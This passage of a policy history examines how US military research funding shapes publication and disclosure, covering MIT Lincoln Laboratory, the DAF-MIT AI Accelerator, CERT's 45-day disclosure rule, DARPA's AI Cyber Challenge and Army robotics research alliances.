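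The rule threatened AI more than most fields because AI had few other sources of funding. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) found that the field's growth had depended largely on public money and most of the federal share came from DARPA and other parts of the Pentagon. Researchers who had used that money to study reasoning or language in general now had to say which military task their work would help with.

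It is hard to tell how much funding AI lost because of the amendment, since the field was disappointing its sponsors at about the same time. According to a history in Communications of the ACM, the magazine of the main computing society, AI researchers conspicuously failed to deliver on the promises of Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders. An official who cut an AI project in the early 1970s might have done so because of the amendment, the disappointing results, or both. The Pentagon also kept paying universities for basic research, and still does through its 6.1 budget. The amendment may well have had more effect on which projects researchers proposed, and how they described them, than on the total funding they received.

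The amendment concerned the purpose of research and placed no limit on publication, so a project with an obvious military use could satisfy Congress and still appear in an open journal. Science for the People, a critic of military funding, wrote in *Resurgent Militarism in Academia* that military work for a time either left the universities or became more obviously military.

### How a paper gets out of Lincoln, and out of the campus

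Lincoln is a federally funded research and development center, one of ten that the Pentagon sponsors. Several agencies pay for its programs, but the money reaches it through a single prime contract with the Air Force, according to MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Facts 2024* (2024). The laboratory had a budget of about $1 billion in fiscal 2024 and a staff of 4,500, according to the *MIT Lincoln Laboratory* page of Kris Yotam's wiki.

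Because the laboratory works under a contract, its authors normally need approval to publish. The laboratory reviews each manuscript first, then sends it to the government sponsor for release. If the sponsor agrees, the paper carries Distribution Statement A, the label for public release, usually with the contract number and a disclaimer that the views are the authors' own. The practice extends beyond papers. In 2026, even the login page of MIT Lincoln Laboratory's conference website carried Statement A and two Air Force contract numbers.

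On the main campus, by contrast, Section 14.2 of MIT's policies requires the provost's prior approval for any project that would involve classification or "other restrictions on publication or access". Between 1975 and 2002, no provost approved one. MIT's *14.1 Research Policy and Research Support*, still in force, rules out restrictive clauses in research agreements except in the rare cases 14.2 allows.

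The 2002 committee wanted to hold this line after the attacks of September 11, 2001, when agencies were starting to label unclassified results "sensitive". It recommended that:

- the campus should host no classified research
- no student should need a security clearance for a thesis
- MIT should continue to refuse any contract that let a sponsor review results for the accidental disclosure of "sensitive" information, because nobody had a consistent definition of the word

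The last of these is stricter than Louisiana Tech's practice, which accepts sponsor review as long as the sponsor cannot veto publication. MIT objected to reviewing papers against a standard that the sponsor could reinterpret after the work was finished.

Suppose two MIT employees, both with 6.2 funding, separately write identical papers on making an image-recognition system mistake one vehicle for another. Under the Carter memo, the professor in Cambridge can normally submit the paper directly to a conference, but the engineer at Lincoln has to wait for the sponsor's approval because he works off campus.

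The committee's main argument for an open campus was that secret research there would "inevitably create two separate classes of individuals", as quoted by MIT News. It also argued that limiting the flow of results would slow science and so damage national security. The first argument is reasonable for students, since secret research on campus could shut a foreign student without a clearance out of half a department. But MIT does have two classes of researcher, employed in different towns, and professors with clearances can work in both places.

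### The AI Accelerator

The Air Force and MIT signed a cooperative agreement for a joint program on May 17, 2019. Inside Defense reported that the Air Force would invest $15 million a year for five years. This is small compared with Lincoln's budget or the $2.5 billion a year that, according to MIT Technology Review, the Air Force was then spending on basic and early-stage research. MIT News' *MIT and U.S. Air Force sign agreement to launch AI Accelerator* described the work as fundamental research, with at least ten planned projects on problems that mattered to both the Air Force and society, such as disaster response and medical readiness. The program is in the Technology Square block, where Draper Laboratory also had its address.

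Air Force staff joined the research teams, as this type of agreement allows. Eleven joined at the start to work with professors and students. Others come for five months as "Phantom" fellows, through a program for serving personnel and civilian officials that *Open-Source High-Speed Flight Surrogate Modeling Framework* (2024) describes. A Phantom fellow and Lincoln staff wrote that paper, which offers open-source software for modeling high-speed flight. The subject is close to hypersonics, a Pentagon priority, so Lincoln's release rules evidently allow a good deal to be published.

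The program's papers acknowledge the agreement, carry the usual disclaimer and note the government's right to reproduce them. By 2024 there were nearly 500 papers, with more than 8,000 citations, according to *Accelerating Into the Future* (2024), by the Department of the Air Force-MIT AI Accelerator. Under MIT policy, giving a sponsor a veto over campus researchers' papers would have required the provost's consent.

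The old boundary is harder to find inside a joint team, though. *Developing a Series of AI Challenges* (Gadepally, Angelides and colleagues, 2022) lists authors from Lincoln, the Air Force and five campus units. Two of them, Vijay Gadepally and Jeremy Kepner, give both a Lincoln and a campus affiliation. A professor who writes a paper with a Lincoln author presumably has to wait for Lincoln to approve its release, even though the professor's own part needs no approval.

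### Public data and who reviews it

Much of the program's public work consists of "challenges", in which a team publishes a dataset, a defined problem, a scoring method and starter code, and invites anyone to do better. Gadepally and colleagues say the program looks for dual-use (civilian and military) problems that private investors are unlikely to fund. One early challenge provided about 40 hours of flight data from around Ottawa for navigating by the Earth's magnetic field, a method that is very hard to jam. Another provides more than 10,000 storm sequences for short-term weather forecasting.

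*Advancing AI Challenges for the United States Department of the Air Force* (Prothmann, Gadepally and colleagues, 2025) describes seven challenges, some new and some already running. For one, the researchers released more than 200,000 radar samples for detecting tornadoes. In another, competitors had to work out from six months of position data how a satellite was behaving and what kind of propulsion it used. Of 126 registered teams, 35 submitted entries. The winning team scored 0.95 out of 1 on the public test data but 0.81 on the hidden data. The organizers found that models trained mostly on simulated satellites had trouble with noisier records of real ones.

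A third challenge, recovering a radio signal when another overlaps it in time and frequency, has closely related civilian and military uses. Prothmann and colleagues present it as a problem of crowded airwaves, and the data are free to download. With interference and noise about 63 times as strong as the wanted signal, one of the team's neural networks got roughly one bit in a thousand wrong, while a standard statistical method got at least one in ten wrong. That result would be useful to both a telephone company and an eavesdropper. In 2026, the project's description on the DAF-MIT AI Accelerator site listed signals intelligence and electronic warfare among the uses.

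Gadepally and colleagues write that every project in the program undergoes "a thorough security policy review" before release, but they do not explain what reviewers look for or whether a review has ever stopped a release. Research on people gets a second kind of review. For a study that recorded the eye movements, voices and other bodily signals of people flying a simulated training aircraft, the researchers went to both MIT's ethics board and the Air Force's office for protecting human subjects.

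Military lawyers took part in the data releases from early on. Gadepally and colleagues recommend that others do the same, because most organizations have an unwieldy process for releasing data and code. Major David Jacobs, the program's chief legal adviser, drew up a data-sharing agreement that I-Connect007's *Historic Agreement Opens U.S. Defense Data to Academia* describes as the first of its kind in the Air Force. Users either sign the agreement or accept a click-through version. Researchers can get data that are too sensitive for public release by accepting terms of use. Other sponsors could copy this approach, which is a useful compromise between publishing data and withholding them.

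Gadepally and colleagues cite the flight paths of student pilots in virtual-reality simulators as an example of data too sensitive to publish, while the radio signals were released freely. This makes sense if review is meant to protect Air Force information, but a reviewer worried about what people could do with a trained model might have decided differently about the two datasets.

### Ethics, objections and the program in 2026

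MIT announced in 2019 that the teams would include "leaders in technology policy, history, and ethics". When the two sides renewed the agreement for another five years in May 2024, they reused much of the 2019 text in their announcement but promised only "leaders in technology". The omission may just be careless editing, but in 2026 the program's project page listed MIT investigators, Lincoln leads and Air Force liaisons, and no one with a named ethics role. Daniela Rus, the program's MIT director, said in both 2019 and 2024 that the program would build societal implications into research "from the outset". The human-subjects reviews are easier to verify than that promise, but they cover only a few projects.

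Some of the research deals with safety, in the sense of making systems reliable. Of the 15 projects on the 2026 page, one aims at language models that are truthful, resist attack and do not leak secrets. Its team wants to share the methods with civilian users. Another studies how AI systems can explain themselves so that people know when to rely on them. Both goals are useful, but according to the page, the first project also has a military purpose, because the department can make only limited use of language models until these weaknesses in them are fixed. Safety research of this kind therefore also removes an obstacle to using the systems in war.

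The objections of 1969 persist. When the program began, MIT Technology Review said it was unclear how the collaboration would be received, and pointed to the backlash at Google over Project Maven, a Pentagon AI program. In *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*, Widder, Gururaja and Suchman (2024) studied the Pentagon's calls for AI research proposals from 2007 to 2023 and described such funding as "enlistment". None of them was at MIT, but the term applies directly to a program that puts airmen on research teams. Open publication does not answer this criticism, which is about the research's purpose.

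In 2019, Maria Zuber, then MIT's vice president for research, defended the program as fitting the university's "core value of service to the nation". She also spoke of researchers "who choose to participate", so joining was voluntary. Rus stressed disaster relief and medicine. Voluntary participation protects a professor's conscience, but it gives less protection to a student whose adviser has joined. The humanitarian emphasis has become harder to sustain. By 2024, the program's prototypes for scheduling aircrew had reached four flying squadrons, and an air operations center was adopting its language tools. The 2026 projects include one on interpreting imagery for intelligence and surveillance.

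The program has engaged more than 150 faculty, researchers and students. All 15 current projects have an Air Force liaison, and all but one have a lead from Lincoln. In August 2025 the program ran two weeks of AI training for the Air Force Test Pilot School, with people from the MQ-9 drone, B-52 and F-35 communities (Epperly and Rodriguez, 2025, *Air Force Test Pilot School Collaborates with DAF-MIT AI Accelerator*). The current agreement runs until 2029.

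## Software flaws: from the CERT center to DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

The Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh is, like Lincoln Laboratory, a federally funded research and development center sponsored by the Pentagon. Since 1988 it has run CERT, a center that handles reports of security flaws in software. CERT helped establish coordinated disclosure, in which whoever finds a flaw tells the product's maker first and the public later, on an agreed schedule. Many companies and governments with no tie to the Pentagon now follow this practice.

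Information about a software flaw is dual-use because a description precise enough for a programmer to fix the flaw often lets an attacker exploit it. Disputes over disclosure have therefore mostly been about when to publish and how much detail to include.

### The worm of 1988

On November 2, 1988, a worm, or self-replicating program, began to spread across the internet, then a research network sponsored by DARPA. Robert Morris, a graduate student, had intended a harmless experiment, but the worm overloaded computers until they could no longer do normal work or relay messages. It hit about 6,000 machines, according to Claims Journal's *Carnegie Mellon Team has Fought Computer Viruses Since 1988* (2015). Computer scientists at universities and research centers spent two days stopping it, mostly by calling and emailing people they already knew. Even so, Slayton and Clarke (2020), in *Trusting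 Infrastructure*, report that the scientists sometimes wondered whether a supposed patch was really another virus.

William Scherlis then wrote to the head of DARPA to recommend a "National Computer Infection Action Team". On November 14 Craig Fields, DARPA's deputy director for research, ran into Larry Druffel, who headed the institute, and they agreed to set up a team in Pittsburgh. The team began without a contract, under what its first manager, Richard Pethia, called "a handshake agreement". DARPA announced the Computer Emergency Response Team on December 6, and the first call came that night. By the end of the week Pethia had found four colleagues to work part-time. Some of the early staff had no experience in computer security.

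DARPA (1988) explained its choice of host in the announcement. No single organization could employ experts on every kind of computer and network, so the center would coordinate outside specialists. The institute already had close ties to the Pentagon, defense and commercial companies, and researchers. DARPA also sponsored the institute to move new software technology into defense systems. Companies may have found it easier to confide in a university institute than in a military agency, though DARPA did not give that as a reason.

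DARPA meant the center to be a prototype for other groups of computer users, and it quickly became one. In 1990 CERT and ten other teams formed a network to share information. Nine of the eleven belonged to US government agencies. The network, renamed the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, had 59 members by September 1996. Slayton and Clarke calculated that 39% of them were commercial and only 8.5% military. CERT's staff helped start Australia's team and vouched for a German academic one, while teams in Japan and South Korea explicitly modeled themselves on CERT. CERT's help was partly self-interested, because hackers abroad were attacking American networks.

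### What CERT kept back

In its early years, CERT usually told the public that a flaw existed without saying how it worked. Paul Vixie (1994) defended this practice on Bugtraq, a mailing list about security flaws, and described the usual sequence. Attackers were often using a flaw before anyone reported it to CERT. CERT then told the vendors, some of whom wrote a patch while others did nothing. Finally, CERT announced that the flaw existed, pointed readers to any patches and suggested workarounds.

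Critics on the same list wanted much faster and fuller notice. Matthew Gream (1994) complained that CERT "sits on" problems while the underground exploits them. He alleged that CERT had known about one program for intercepting network traffic around 18 months before issuing a warning, and called this gross negligence. He gave no evidence for the 18 months, but his general objection was sound. If attackers already know about a flaw, secrecy mainly keeps defenders from learning about it.

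Vixie's side also had a point, because most system managers could not write their own fix and had to wait for the vendor. A detailed notice would have helped attackers before it helped those managers. Pat Myrto (1994) proposed a compromise that he said many others also favored. The finder would first tell the vendor, then publish a partial notice warning that the rest would follow in about a week, and finally publish everything, with a fix if possible.

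CERT adopted a deadline six years later. Shawn Hernan, who led its vulnerability handling team, announced it to Bugtraq's readers on October 3, 2000, in *New CERT/CC Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* (Hernan, 2000). From October 9, CERT would disclose every flaw 45 days after the first report, whether or not the vendor had a patch. It could publish sooner if attackers were already using the flaw, or later if the fix required changing a technical standard. It would tell vendors its plans in advance and credit whoever reported the flaw.

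The CERT center published its reasons along with the policy (CERT/CC, 2000). It said that 45 days was already a tough deadline for a large company and that a shorter one would not realistically help. It also rejected waiting indefinitely for a fix, because people who saw no responsible way to disclose a flaw often felt forced to publish it themselves to pressure the vendor.

CERT still refused to publish exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a flaw, because it thought they helped few people and harmed many. Elias Levy of SecurityFocus, which ran Bugtraq, disagreed. ZDNet UK's *CERT to disclose software flaws* reported that he thought an exploit was often the best explanation of a problem and sometimes the only proof that would make a vendor act.

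Under CERT's 45-day rule, publication goes ahead unless someone gives CERT a reason to change the date, so a vendor gains nothing by ignoring the report. The disclosure clause in Pentagon contracts has the opposite default, because an official's silence blocks publication. *CERT will publicize all new security vulnerabilities within 45 days* (Menke, 2000) describes CERT, which adopted this limit on secrecy, as "Defense Department-funded".

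### From discovery to public notice

Suppose a researcher finds a flaw in a file-sharing program on June 1, and the company that makes it does not answer her emails. On June 8 she asks CERT for help. Its staff try to verify the report and decide whether to take the case, following the steps in CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process*. They accept it and first try to reach the company on June 10. Publication is then due on July 25. (The policy itself counts from the initial report, which would make it July 23, but CERT's guidance to vendors counts from the first attempt at contact.)

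The company can use those weeks to write a patch, and it can ask for more time. CERT may publish early if it learns that attackers are using the flaw. The flaw also gets an entry in CVE, the common catalog of known flaws, so that everyone refers to it by the same number.

Private warnings about software flaws can leak, as happened to CERT in March 2003. CERT had warned vendors about a cryptographic weakness in Kerberos, a widely used system for logging in to networks. An anonymous person posted the warning to a public mailing list on March 15, two days before the official bulletin came out. The same person leaked two more CERT reports, including one on a flaw in a code library used by Sun Microsystems and others. That report appeared on March 16, but the official advisory did not follow until late on March 19, so anyone who read the list had about three days' head start. Hernan estimated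 that some 50 vendors had access to all three reports, according to eWeek's *CERT, Feds Consider New Reporting Process*. A flaw in shared code affects many companies, and each one that CERT warns could leak the report.

Early warnings are valuable, so people also quarreled over who should get them. CERT agreed to give advance alerts to members of the Internet Security Alliance, a private industry group. Some press reports interpreted this as a publicly funded center selling its data for $2,500 to $50,000 a year. Linux Today's *CERT defends vulnerability info restrictions* said this was not quite right, since CERT would not collect the money directly.

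The 45-day rule was still in force in 2026. CERT also wrote a general manual, *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (Householder, Wassermann and colleagues, 2017). The Pentagon paid for it, and it carries Distribution Statement A. According to HackerOne's *Global Vulnerability Policy Map*, European Union law now requires makers of connected products to have a coordinated disclosure policy, with full compliance due in December 2027.

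CERT's critics had proposed staged disclosure years before it adopted a deadline, and the prospect of publication on Bugtraq gave vendors a reason to cooperate. CERT added a permanent staff that anyone could call and a schedule that everyone knew in advance. The military funded both, but civilians seem to have adopted the practice because it was useful to them.

### Flaws without a patch

In 2023 the Software Engineering Institute set up an AI Security Incident Response Team. Its researchers had concluded that summer that AI needed its own methods for handling security incidents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Share Lessons from the World's First AI Security Incident Response Team*. Carnegie Mellon University's *Software Engineering Institute Establishes AI Security Incident Response Team* describes how the team analyzes threats to AI systems, responds to incidents and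 researches ways to reduce vulnerabilities.

The AI team adopted CERT's basic procedure. By July 2026 people could report AI flaws through FLARE-AI, which passes reports to the platform that CERT already uses for software. Experts from CERT and the AI team review each report and, if it seems warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected developers, vendors and integrators, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU researchers help close a critical security gap across AI platforms*. As with software flaws, people report to one place, and developers learn of the flaw before the public does.

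The rest of the procedure fits AI less well. A typical software flaw is a mistake in particular lines of code. The vendor corrects those lines, users install the new version, and anyone can test whether the problem is gone. The developer of the image-recognition system in the vehicle paper can retrain it on the misleading images, but slight variations of them may still fool it. Those variations may also fool other developers' systems, which share no code with the first but learned from similar data. If the developer released the model for download, people will keep running old copies.

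After 45 days, there may be no fix to install. CERT foresaw a version of this problem in 2000 and allowed more time for "hard" changes such as revising a standard. Hard changes may be the norm for AI models, and a deadline puts little useful pressure on a company that does not know how to fix the flaw. Publishing the flaw can still be worthwhile because it warns users not to rely on the system for certain jobs.

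What counts as a flaw can also be unclear. A program that crashes is plainly broken, but people may disagree about whether a model's answer is biased or merely unwelcome. In *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee argue that machine learning needs a specialized process because reporting of AI harms is still largely improvised.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA's next large project in this field was the AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year competition announced in August 2023 and run with ARPA-H, the government's agency for advanced health research. Teams had to build a "cyber reasoning system", a program that uses AI to find and repair security flaws without human help. The targets were open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse. Hospitals, banks and utilities depend on such code, and the people who maintain it often have little money.

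Four AI companies took part as partners. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each gave technical support and $350,000 in model credits for the final, or $50,000 per team, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). Microsoft gave cloud credits for the semifinal. It also supplied expert advice, as did the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), part of the Linux Foundation.

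Forty-two teams competed in the semifinal in August 2024, and seven reached the final a year later. The final ran for about 143 hours, and the teams could not touch their systems during that time. The organizers took real projects and planted flaws in them, mostly new ones modeled on old mistakes, so that the AI models could not simply recall the answers from their training data. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a detailed study of the competition by a group that includes members of the winning team, set out the scoring:

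- A proof of vulnerability, meaning an input that triggers the flaw, earned up to 2 points.
- A working patch earned up to 6 points.
- A correct judgment on whether somebody else's bug report was valid earned up to 1 point.
- Linking these results correctly in one report earned up to 7 points, and linking them wrongly could cost as much.

Late answers were worth less, and a high rate of wrong answers reduced a team's score. The organizers gave more points for repairs than for discoveries because repairs are more useful to maintainers.

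| Planted flaws | Semifinal, 2024 | Final, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 59 | 63 |
| Found by at least one team | 22 (37%) | 54 (86%) |
| Patched by at least one team | 15 (25%) | 43 (68%) |
| Patched, as a share of those found | 68% | 80% |

DARPA first put the total number of planted flaws in the final at 70 and later corrected it to 63, which raised the share found from 77% to 86%. Its corrected account also describes the 68% as a share of the flaws that teams identified, but that figure is correct only as a share of all planted flaws.

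The improvement over one year is large, but the two rounds are not strictly comparable because the targets and budgets differed and commercial models had improved in the meantime. For the final, the organizers also dropped a semifinal rule that let teams submit patches only for flaws they had found themselves.

Many of the planted flaws were also fairly easy to find. Zhang and colleagues later ran a standard fuzzer, a tool that feeds a program varied inputs until it fails, and found 34 of the 63. But the teams' systems found 22 flaws that the fuzzer missed, which the study attributes mainly to language models' ability to understand code. Reliability strongly affected the ranking. Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two South Korean universities, won with 392.8 points against 219.4 for Trail of Bits, a New York company. Its lead grew mostly after the second- and third-place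 systems stopped working partway through the competition.

### Cost and correctness

DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task and compared this with bug bounties, the rewards that companies pay for reported flaws, which range from hundreds of dollars to hundreds of thousands. The comparison makes the AI systems look cheaper than they were, because a "task" was any successful submission and a single flaw could account for several. According to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, the teams together spent $359,000 on computing and AI models, or about $8,300 for each of the 43 planted flaws they patched. This overstates what one system would cost, because seven teams were working on the same flaws, but it is a better guide to the cost of a repair than $152. Neither figure includes salaries or prizes.

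The patches were also less dependable than they appear from the headline results. A patch can stop a program from crashing and still be wrong, for example by hiding the symptom or by changing what the program does. Zhang and colleagues tried two simpler AI agents on the same flaws and had people check the results. Among patches that had passed every automatic test, 38% of one agent's and 46% of the other's were wrong. The best finalists did better, with about 84% of patches right for Team Atlanta and 100% for Shellphish, an academic team that filtered its patches strictly. For two other finalists, only 32% and 23% of patches were right.

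*From AIxCC to OpenSSF* (Diecks, 2026) reports that a later review of 630 AI-written patches found that between 20% and 40% were wrong despite passing the automated checks. For now, people still have to read each patch, and open-source projects are short of people with time to do so.

### The real flaws

The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. In the semifinal they found one in the database program SQLite, which the organizers reported under that project's rules. For the final, DARPA announced 18 real flaws and 11 patches. Zhang and colleagues count 25 flaws in ten projects, 12 of them patched. In *Hack to the Future*, Helen Woeste of the Open Source Technology Improvement Fund, which managed the disclosures, reports 27 issues that engineers could reproduce. The totals probably differ because people counted at different stages of checking.

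The engineers confirmed every issue before telling the maintainers and included a patch in several cases. Some of the 27 issues were not security problems by the project's standards. Apache POI, for example, warns users to expect errors when it processes documents, so it does not count an ordinary error as a flaw. Maintainers had fixed other issues before receiving the reports, probably because teams had already submitted their testing code to the projects and it had found the same bugs.

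This was coordinated disclosure much as CERT had practiced it, with a neutral party between whoever found a flaw and the software's maker. People needed many rounds of testing to do that work, whereas the competition had lasted six days.

### Open source as a condition

DARPA (2024) announced after the semifinal that teams had to agree to release their systems as open source before they could accept prize money or enter the final. Few would have wanted to refuse, since the top three prizes were $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million. Four teams released their systems on the day of the results in August 2025, and the other three released theirs later.

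Most of the Pentagon's rules on publication govern whether researchers may publish. In the AI Cyber Challenge, DARPA required them to publish and, as in the Carter memo, set the terms before there were any results. DARPA's director, Stephen Winchell, said the technology would give defenders a "much-needed edge" at a time when adversaries were using AI to amplify their attacks.

There are good reasons to expect defenders to gain more than attackers. Skilled attackers, especially governments, can pay for their own tools, while volunteers who maintain code libraries usually cannot. Maintainers can run a system on new code before releasing it and remove flaws before any attacker sees them. Each repair protects everyone who installs the update. The scoring also pushed teams to build systems that were good at repair, which is of little use to an attacker.

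The objection to releasing these systems is that an attacker needs only the part that finds flaws, while a defender, to benefit at all, must also write a correct patch, persuade the maintainers to accept it and wait for users to install it. A proof of vulnerability shows an attacker where to look, even though it is not a complete attack and may only crash the program. In 2000 CERT declined to publish exploits because many more people would suffer from them than benefit. The same reasoning counts against releasing a tool that produces the beginnings of exploits, though more weakly, because these systems can also repair flaws.

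In its account of the final, DARPA mentions no test of how much the systems would help an attacker. Such a test would have been useful because nobody can withdraw an open-source release. Frontier AI companies have since been more cautious, restricting access to some models with strong hacking skills.

### The released systems since 2025

At first the release did little for either side. *OSS-CRS* (Chin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined all seven systems more than half a year after the final and judged them "largely unusable" outside the teams that built them. The winning system needed more than 20 virtual machines in a cloud environment that the organizers had since shut down. Each team had also built its system as a single block, so nobody could combine one team's method of finding flaws with another's method of repair. The judgment may be a little harsh, since three teams had by then published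 standalone versions and a fourth had written a guide to running its system locally, but it does show that released code is not always usable.

Chin and colleagues, several of whom belonged to the winning team, built a common framework that runs bug-finding systems like those in the challenge on an ordinary machine and limits their spending on AI models. They moved the winning system onto it and found ten new bugs in eight projects, three of them serious. By the time OpenSSF adopted the framework in April 2026, Team Atlanta had used it to find 25 flaws in 16 projects.

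Other finalists have also continued their work. According to Woeste, the FuzzingBrain team has found 62 flaws in 26 projects. Maintainers have confirmed 43 of them and patched 36. The 42-b3yond-6ug team has found 12 in the Linux kernel and related components.

These results support DARPA's argument, but they come from the teams that built the systems rather than from the maintainers the release was supposed to help. They also cannot show how much attackers have gained, because attackers do not publish their totals. By late 2026 the question mattered less than it had in 2025, since general-purpose AI models could find flaws without this software.

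Maintainers now have more reports than they can handle. Chin and colleagues recount that the curl project, which makes a widely used data transfer tool, closed its bounty program after AI-written submissions overwhelmed its reviewers. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a 2026 GitHub and Microsoft pilot in which staff reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked, private reports for six projects.

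Industry has begun to build its own versions of CERT. Athena, a coalition of two dozen companies, collects AI findings, removes duplicates and sends them to maintainers in batches. SC Media's *New coalition aims to streamline open source bug fixes* (2026) reported that Athena had processed more than 20,000 findings and written over 2,000 patches. The Linux Foundation's Akrites has a shared response team and a standard process for coordinated disclosure.

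AI also makes the waiting period riskier. Open-source developers work in public, so a discussion or a small change to the code can reveal a flaw before the official notice. Anil Madhavapeddy argues that AI agents can turn such clues into working exploits, so projects need to patch and release much faster (InfoQ, *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure*, 2026). CERT chose 45 days because a large company would struggle to meet a shorter deadline. If Madhavapeddy is right, many projects, including some with only one or two volunteers, will have to release fixes sooner than that.

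## The US Army's collaborative research alliances

Since 1996 the Army Research Laboratory has paid companies and universities to do research jointly with its own scientists, in arrangements it calls alliances. The sponsor of an ordinary grant influences the project mainly when it writes the terms and when it decides whether to renew. In an alliance the Army also helps plan the work. In the newer programs it supplies software and test sites and suggests how to measure success, and these choices can affect safety practice as much as a rule about publishing papers.

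### From the Federated Laboratory to the alliances

The Army called its first version of these alliances the Federated Laboratory. The Army's chief of staff wanted help getting digital technology to troops on the battlefield. The Army Research Laboratory knew too little about making many separate systems work together, so it turned to industry, as Lyons and Ratches explain in *External Collaboration in Army Science and Technology* (2013), a National Defense University study. In 1996 the laboratory made three five-year awards, for sensors, telecommunications and displays, each worth about $5 million to $6 million a year.

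For each award, a company assembled and led a consortium of other companies and universities. A laboratory employee, the collaborative alliance manager, handled the government's side, and the laboratory and the consortium planned the research together. The laboratory used cooperative agreements because it wanted to learn the subject as well as buy results.

Much of the teaching was supposed to happen through staff exchange. The original goal was for 20% of the staff on each side to be working at the other's site at any one time. The alliances never came close because it was too hard to relocate that many key people, and later agreements dropped the figure.

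A second competition in 2001 produced five consortia, now called Collaborative Technology Alliances. The laboratory had the option to extend each one by three years, and did so for three of them. In 2006 it set up a joint alliance with the British Ministry of Defence, and IBM led the alliance in both countries. US export rules allowed the partners to exchange basic research results but required case-by-case clearance to share applied technology.

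### The Robotics alliance and the 2013 study

The second Robotics Collaborative Technology Alliance began in 2010 with initial funding of $63.2 million. General Dynamics led it, and the partners included Carnegie Mellon University, the University of Pennsylvania and Boston Dynamics, known for its legged robots. Their task was to make highly autonomous unmanned vehicles.

Most alliances depended on basic research money (6.1). According to Lyons and Ratches, the Robotics alliance had $4.5 million in 6.1 money and $6.5 million for applied research (6.2), apparently per year. The Army's tank and vehicle center, which had 6.3 money, was ready to take over promising results. A single method could therefore pass through three budget categories on its way to a vehicle. Under the Carter memo, Carnegie Mellon's campus work normally counted as fundamental research whether it was funded by 6.1 or 6.2,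 but Boston Dynamics' work normally counted only if it was funded by 6.1.

Everyone Lyons and Ratches interviewed said that consortium members had assigned top people to the work. They also valued the improved collaboration across disciplines. An alliance on very small robots had produced more than 500 publications, and the laboratory had hired several of the alliance's doctoral students. Grants to individual researchers let the Army watch a wider range of fields, and some interviewees worried that a few large projects were drawing money away from those grants.

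Lyons had directed the laboratory and Ratches was on its staff, so theirs was an inside view. They acknowledged that no independent body had evaluated the alliances, since the National Research Council board that assessed the laboratory left them out, and they recommended a proper review. They also listed nine questions for Army managers on topics such as publications, hiring and staff rotation, but none about safety.

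One of the nine matters for publication, though the study does not make the connection. Some interviewees thought at least some of the alliances' work would be more accurately labeled 6.2, because Pentagon policy reserves 6.1 for research that does not address a specific problem and the alliances were plainly meant to solve Army problems. If officials had relabeled the work, the companies in the alliances would no longer have automatically counted as doing fundamental research, and they would have lost the presumption that they could publish.

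### SARA and TBAM

Two newer programs are smaller and have no lead company. Each recipient signs its own cooperative agreement with the laboratory, which connects them all. The Army Research Laboratory's *Scalable Adaptive Resilient Autonomy (SARA)* describes the first program. The laboratory updated this call for proposals in April 2024 for the program's fourth cycle. The laboratory's *Tactical Behaviors for Autonomous Maneuver Collaborative Research Program (TBAM-CRP)* (2024) describes the second.

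SARA's fourth cycle is about robots that keep going when conditions get worse. They must cross several kilometers of forest with little or no GPS and perhaps an outdated map. One of its two topics covers groups of robots that must keep cooperating after they lose radio contact with their operators or one another. The other covers four-legged robots, which might climb over a log that a wheeled vehicle would have to drive around.

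TBAM is more openly about fighting. In its 2024 scenario, "Preparation for Contact", a team of robots has just detected an unidentified group in hostile territory. The group may not have noticed the robots, or it may already be maneuvering against them. The team has to gain an advantage in the short time before the encounter begins, for example by taking a position with good cover or by learning more about the group than it reveals about itself.

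| | SARA, fourth cycle | TBAM, second cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Type of research | Applied (6.2) | Basic (6.1) |
| Expected funding | $2.5 million in total | $2.1 million a year |
| First award period | 1 year, then up to 3 more | 2 years, then up to 2 more |
| Main setting for tests | Army test site in Maryland | Simulation |
| Reviewers of proposals | Government and outside experts | Government scientists and managers |
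| Reports that must be publicly releasable | Summary, slides and final report | None listed |

Recipients in both programs meet their Army counterparts every two weeks, which may be a more realistic way to share knowledge than moving a fifth of the staff. TBAM teams also present their progress at annual reviews, which the laboratory uses to decide whose funding to extend. One of its criteria for SARA is how much a project can contribute to the Army's own test vehicles and code.

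### What recipients can publish

A SARA recipient must produce three publicly releasable documents: a half-page summary for the first meeting, two slides two weeks later, and a final report of up to ten pages. Recipients whose funding continues must produce a new summary and slides, then a report, each year, all also releasable. A short account of the work is therefore releasable by default, although recipients can meet the condition by leaving out whatever they could not release. The laboratory and the recipient agree on fuller products, such as algorithms and labeled datasets, when they settle the award, and the call does not require those to be releasable.

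The award sections of the SARA call contain no publication clause of their own and instead refer applicants to federal regulations, the Pentagon's general research terms and a supplement from the Army's contracting office. The call cites the Department of Defense's *DoD R&D General Terms and Conditions* (2023), but the terms in force on the day of the award apply. The Army planned to make its awards on November 1, 2024, just after the Department of Defense published its *DoD R&D General Terms and Conditions* (2024). An early edition of the supplement, the Army Contracting Command's *Research General Terms and Conditions* (2016), requires approval for research on people and animals but does not provide for review of papers.

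A professor who wants to know whether the Army could hold back a paper therefore has to read several documents and then the award itself. The Carter memo requires an award's limits on publication to match those in the call, so if the call has none, an applicant could reasonably argue that the award must leave them free to publish.

SARA applicants must also submit a data plan and state in it if national security or controlled unclassified information will keep data from the public. The Army Research Laboratory expects recipients to publish jointly with its own researchers, and those papers presumably need Army clearance, much as a paper with a Lincoln Laboratory co-author needs Lincoln's.

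Publication is better protected under TBAM, the program on outmaneuvering an enemy, than under SARA, the program on crossing a forest, because TBAM's money is 6.1. If a company engineer wrote the vehicle paper for TBAM, it would count as fundamental research by default, whereas under SARA its status would depend on the award terms.

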